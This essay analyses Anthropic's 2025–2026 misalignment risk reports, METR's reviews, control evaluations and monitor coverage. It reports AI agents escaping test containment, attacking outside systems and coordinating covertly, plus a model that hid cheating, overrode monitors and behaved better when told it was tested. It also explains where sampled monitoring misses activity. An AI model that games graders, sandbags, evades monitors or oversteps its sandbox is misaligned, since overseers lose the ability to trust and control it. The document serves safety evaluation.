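No developer appears to have published a numerical probability that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe. In the pilot, Anthropic said it did not understand the pathways well enough to reach a consensus on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the reports it introduced in February "quantify risk", but in the first it rates the risk of sabotage only as "very low but not negligible".

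The closest thing to a figure is in a footnote about severity. Anthropic gives priority to harmful actions that would greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by at least 50% relative to what it was before. If the likelihood were 2%, for instance, a 50% increase would raise it to 3%. If the model had a 1% chance of taking such an action, it would add 0.01 percentage points to the likelihood of a catastrophe. The footnote gives only the 50%, so a reader would have to guess the other two numbers to do this calculation.

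Verbal ratings are also easy to get wrong. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card (the document describing a model's abilities and safety tests) for Mythos 5. The summary had rated the alignment risk "low", while the body of the card said "very low". Seven weeks later, the August report rated the risk from the same model "low". Neither term was defined, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk had risen by 10% or by a factor of ten.

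### The case for Claude Opus 4

The pilot relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic supported the second claim partly with tests that resemble control evaluations. In SHADE-Arena, Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without getting caught. With extended reasoning on, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, so it was far easier to catch than an older Claude model. In another test, Opus 4 had to do deliberately poor machine-learning research while a weaker model monitored it. Generally, either the sabotage was obvious often enough for the monitor to catch it, or the research was good enough not to count as sabotage.

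Anthropic did not turn these results into an upper limit on the model's chance of success. It was not highly confident in its elicitation and thought better prompts might noticeably improve the scores. It described its effort on SHADE-Arena as moderate, and a small amount of extra training there had not worked. An upper limit based on these scores might therefore have been too low.

As outside reviewers, METR staff read an unredacted version of the report, saw internal evidence and interviewed key employees for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They agreed that the risk was very low and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about each of the nine pathways.

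METR mainly criticized the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. The pilot did not specify how complex a task had to be before the model would reveal its reasoning. METR thought the claim failed for simple reasoning, such as noticing that it was being tested, because the model might not need to write such thoughts down. Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident that its monitoring was reliable and that the model was rarely inclined to misbehave. It still considered such hidden reasoning unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

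The two organisations also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be unreliable, because the company would then give it less important work. METR replied that the model might accept this to hide how capable it was, or to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic fixed some of the problems in the meantime, and METR considered none of them critical. But readers have to take some of this on trust, because the argument depended on assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, and METR could not publish the answers.

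A later METR review, of a different risk, shows how thin the evidence behind a rating can be. The risk is that AI could automate research so fast that society can't keep up. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company based its February rating for this risk mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of the staff and had all given the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

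### Experience with earlier models

The April update divides the risk from Mythos Preview into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. A control evaluation estimates the chance of success. Anthropic based its assessment of that chance on the design and coverage of its monitoring and security, tests of how well they worked, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly.

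Part of the case that the model would not attempt anything harmful was that earlier models had not. Customers and employees had used those models heavily, including in high-stakes work, and Anthropic believed that none of them was good enough at hiding to pursue a consistent dangerous goal for so long without showing warning signs.

Weeks or months of public use can therefore justify some confidence, but how much depends on what a scheming model would do in that time. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of scheming, and a schemer has a 50% chance of revealing itself during its first weeks in public. If no scheming is seen in those weeks, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 5.3%. If a patient schemer would have only a 5% chance of revealing itself, the chance falls only to 9.5%.

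Anthropic also raised the possibility that a model might decide it must not get caught, and so do nothing noticeable for many months after its release. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or anything weaker would do this without some earlier failure that revealed the danger. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

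In the April update, Anthropic also admits errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic revised it to clarify that one red-teaming exercise had covered a key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. A limit from such an exercise would apply only to that component.

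### The formal model of August 2026

In August, Anthropic set out its reasoning as a formula that adds up the expected catastrophic harm from all "misaligned computations" by the covered models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a Substack review by thezvi, quotes most of the claims behind the formula. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for Claude. It counts even if the output looks harmless.

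The first step separates misalignment that someone caused on purpose, for example by tampering with the training data, from misalignment that arose by itself. It then separates harm through the eight listed pathways from harm by any other route:

total risk = risk from deliberate tampering + natural risk outside the eight pathways + natural risk through the eight pathways

Anthropic rates the first two terms as low. For the first, it argues that tampering would be hard to do unnoticed and that few people would have a motive. For the second, it argues that its staff thought carefully about what might go wrong and came up with the eight pathways.

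The next step splits the third term by kind of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think that the model probably has it. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would show up over a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = P(this kind occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents

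Anthropic gives most of these factors a verbal level. The table adds an invented percentage to each, treating the harm as the chance that a catastrophe would follow if nobody intervened:

| Kind of misalignment | Occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented | Invented risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (90%) | Low (0.1%) | Low (10%) | 0.009% |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (0.5%) | No level given (50%) | Somewhat low (20%) | 0.05% |
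| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (1%) | See previous column | Low (10%) | 0.1% |

The invented risks add up to about 0.16%. Someone else could reasonably read every "low", "somewhat low" and "very low" as twice the percentage in the table. Each row contains two such factors, so the total would be four times as high, or about 0.64%. Two people can therefore agree with every rating in the report and still disagree substantially about the risk.

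Of the three columns, the share of harm that nobody prevents is closest to what a control evaluation measures. With a suitable red team, Anthropic could replace "low" in that column with a tested upper limit for each pathway. The other two columns would still depend on judgement.

### Covert capabilities

Most of the ratings depend on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which a model could use to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it. As evidence, Anthropic reports that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave.

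If Claim 1 is true, a lack of observed sabotage is good evidence that there isn't any. Anthropic accepts that if Claim 1 is false, many of its other claims fail too. A model that could hide severe misalignment from the tests could probably also hide its actions from the monitors, so the factors in the formula are not independent. Continuing with the invented figures, suppose the risk would be 7% if Claim 1 were false. A 5% chance that it is false would then triple the total risk from 0.16% to 0.5%.

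The evidence for Claim 1 comes mostly from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong about these capabilities. It also reports that its models, when asked to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, did not name the ones Anthropic already knew about. This is reassuring only if the models named every weakness they thought of.

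An Anthropic experiment shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on context. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to maximise its score by any means. When it knew of a grader or a reward, it usually pursued the highest score, even in ways it had not learned in training. When the researchers said they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. But it cheated significantly less on one set of impossible programming tasks when they presented the tasks as a test of cheating. It looked fairly well aligned in situations without a reward or grader. An evaluator who tested it only in those situations, or who announced what the test was for, would have underestimated the problem.

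### Objections to the ratings

Anthropic concluded that the risk through the eight pathways was very low, but raised the overall rating to "low" because of increased uncertainty. It said that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating of "very low". The newsletter thezvi strongly disagrees, arguing that the total risk can't be lower than the risk from deliberate tampering alone, which Anthropic rates as "low". The newsletter leans towards rating the risk "medium", but notes that the terms have no strict definitions.

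Another objection is that the eight pathways are a biased sample. Anthropic designed its defences with these pathways in mind, so success against them is little evidence of how the defences would handle a ninth that nobody anticipated. Evaluators have the same problem when their red team misses an attack. A fairer test would use dangers that the designers had not seen in advance.

thezvi also disputes the claim that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment would be "somewhat likely" to be prevented. If such misalignment exists, it has already escaped the tests, so the people who missed it are unlikely to stop the harm. On this view, the 20% in the table should be much closer to 100%. Changing it to 90% would raise the invented total from 0.16% to 0.33%.

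Relying on the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment also seems questionable. Under Anthropic's scheme, a model that behaves badly only when it is confident that nobody is testing it counts as context-dependent, however many real tasks it would sabotage. Anthropic is less confident about this kind of misalignment than about the pervasive kind. thezvi finds Anthropic's arguments here weak because they mostly appeal to experience, but considers the conclusion probably right for now.

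### Monitoring a sample

Anthropic expects to prevent most of the harm from known and context-dependent misalignment because a model would probably need several attempts to succeed. Many of those attempts would be monitored, the monitors would probably detect at least one, and staff would then respond. This is the race between success and detection described earlier, and the outcome depends on how much of the model's activity is monitored.

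ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, shows that coverage varied widely. One monitor read all the output of the most common kinds of AI agent when they used extended reasoning. Other kinds of activity were covered by much smaller samples, some of them well under 1%, and Anthropic did not monitor some use at all.

The difference matters a great deal for an argument that requires only one detection. For example, a hypothetical perfect monitor that reads a random 25% of activity has a 94% chance of seeing at least one of ten attempts. If it reads only 1%, that chance is less than 10%, and it has a 37% chance of missing all of 100 attempts. A model that knew which activity the monitors skipped could avoid detection more often. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps.

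The monitors also flag far more cases than people can read. An automated second stage removes common false alarms, and staff then read about 50 records a week. According to thezvi, the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the real problems that the first stage had found. If it discarded half of the real problems at random, the chance that a monitor reading 25% of activity would detect at least one of ten attempts would fall from 94% to 74%. If it tended to discard the same kind of problem, a model could repeat that kind with little risk of detection.

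A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system and found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic. None was as severe as those the company already knew about, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. These results are partly reassuring, although another search would probably find more weaknesses.

### Incidents that tested the premises

Several incidents in 2026 gave direct evidence about whether safeguards work as developers assume:

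| What happened | When someone noticed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week after it ended | Containment and prompt detection |
| Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests | Months after the first case, in a review prompted by the events at OpenAI | Containment, prompt detection and complete records |
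| An AI agent deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive Anthropic system | When the jobs disappeared | Coverage of the monitors |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractors' traffic | After about eleven months | Whether the stated safeguards were in use |

Containment failed in the first two cases. Evaluators rely on a test environment to keep a model's actions away from real systems when they let a red team try dangerous attacks. OpenAI's environment was also supposed to keep the agents apart, but METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An estimate that treats copies of a model as separate attackers would not have covered this. Anthropic says the incident reduced its confidence that severe misalignment would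 be easy to notice.

Detection was also slow. Under the formula for late responses, a week's delay would add about 29 percentage points to the risk if a model made one attempt an hour, each with a 0.2% chance of success.

Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching the records of about 141,000 test runs. That is a rate of one in 47,000, with a 95% upper limit of about one in 18,000 if the runs were independent. But the limit is valid only if the search covered every record and would have recognised every break-in. It missed one set of transcripts, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. A fourth case among the same runs would have raised the limit only to about one in 15,000. The unsearched records are a larger problem, because no calculation from the searched ones can limit how many break-ins they contain.

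There was no record to search in the case of the deleted jobs. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task. That agent started other agents, which also ran outside the monitoring system and with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted the jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this. An evaluator couldn't tell whether to count the deletion as an accident or a failed attempt.

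### Ten runs out of 122

Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did the most to raise Anthropic's rating. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet. According to ai.rud.is, there were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code accepted into open-source software. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its August report.

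Ten out of 122 is 8%, and if the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit would be about 14%. But all 122 runs used the same challenge, so they provide little evidence about how often models would do this on other tasks. Combining results from several models also hides the differences between them.

The result is mainly evidence about whether a model will attempt something harmful unprompted. It could raise a developer's estimate of overall risk, but not its conditional estimate, which already assumes an attack. The runs can't show how often an attempt would get past the safeguards, because AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and tested Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without the filters that usually block dangerous cybersecurity work.

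The other incidents are limited as evidence too. None was a catastrophe. Several happened because people had set up a test wrongly, and the safeguards around an ordinary deployment might have stopped the same actions. There is also little sign that the models were scheming, in the sense of pursuing a hidden long-term goal. METR thought that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

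No one can tell from these cases how many others went unnoticed. Developers found the known cases through visible damage, outside tests, or searches prompted by an earlier incident. A model that acted rarely and left no damage might have escaped detection by all three.

### Correcting an earlier rating

The gap in the biological-weapons filters shows how a safety rating can be wrong even when the calculation is correct, though it concerns people misusing AI rather than scheming. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology requests did not run on traffic from contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time.

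Anthropic later used another AI model to search the transcripts it had kept. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, staff read 62 transcripts the search had flagged and 30 chosen at random from the contractors' own red-teaming work, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

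It nevertheless raised its February rating for this category from "very low" to "low", because that report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Because of the discovery, it also saw an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A control evaluation run in February with the filters on would have missed the same gap, because it would have measured safeguards that part of the real deployment lacked.
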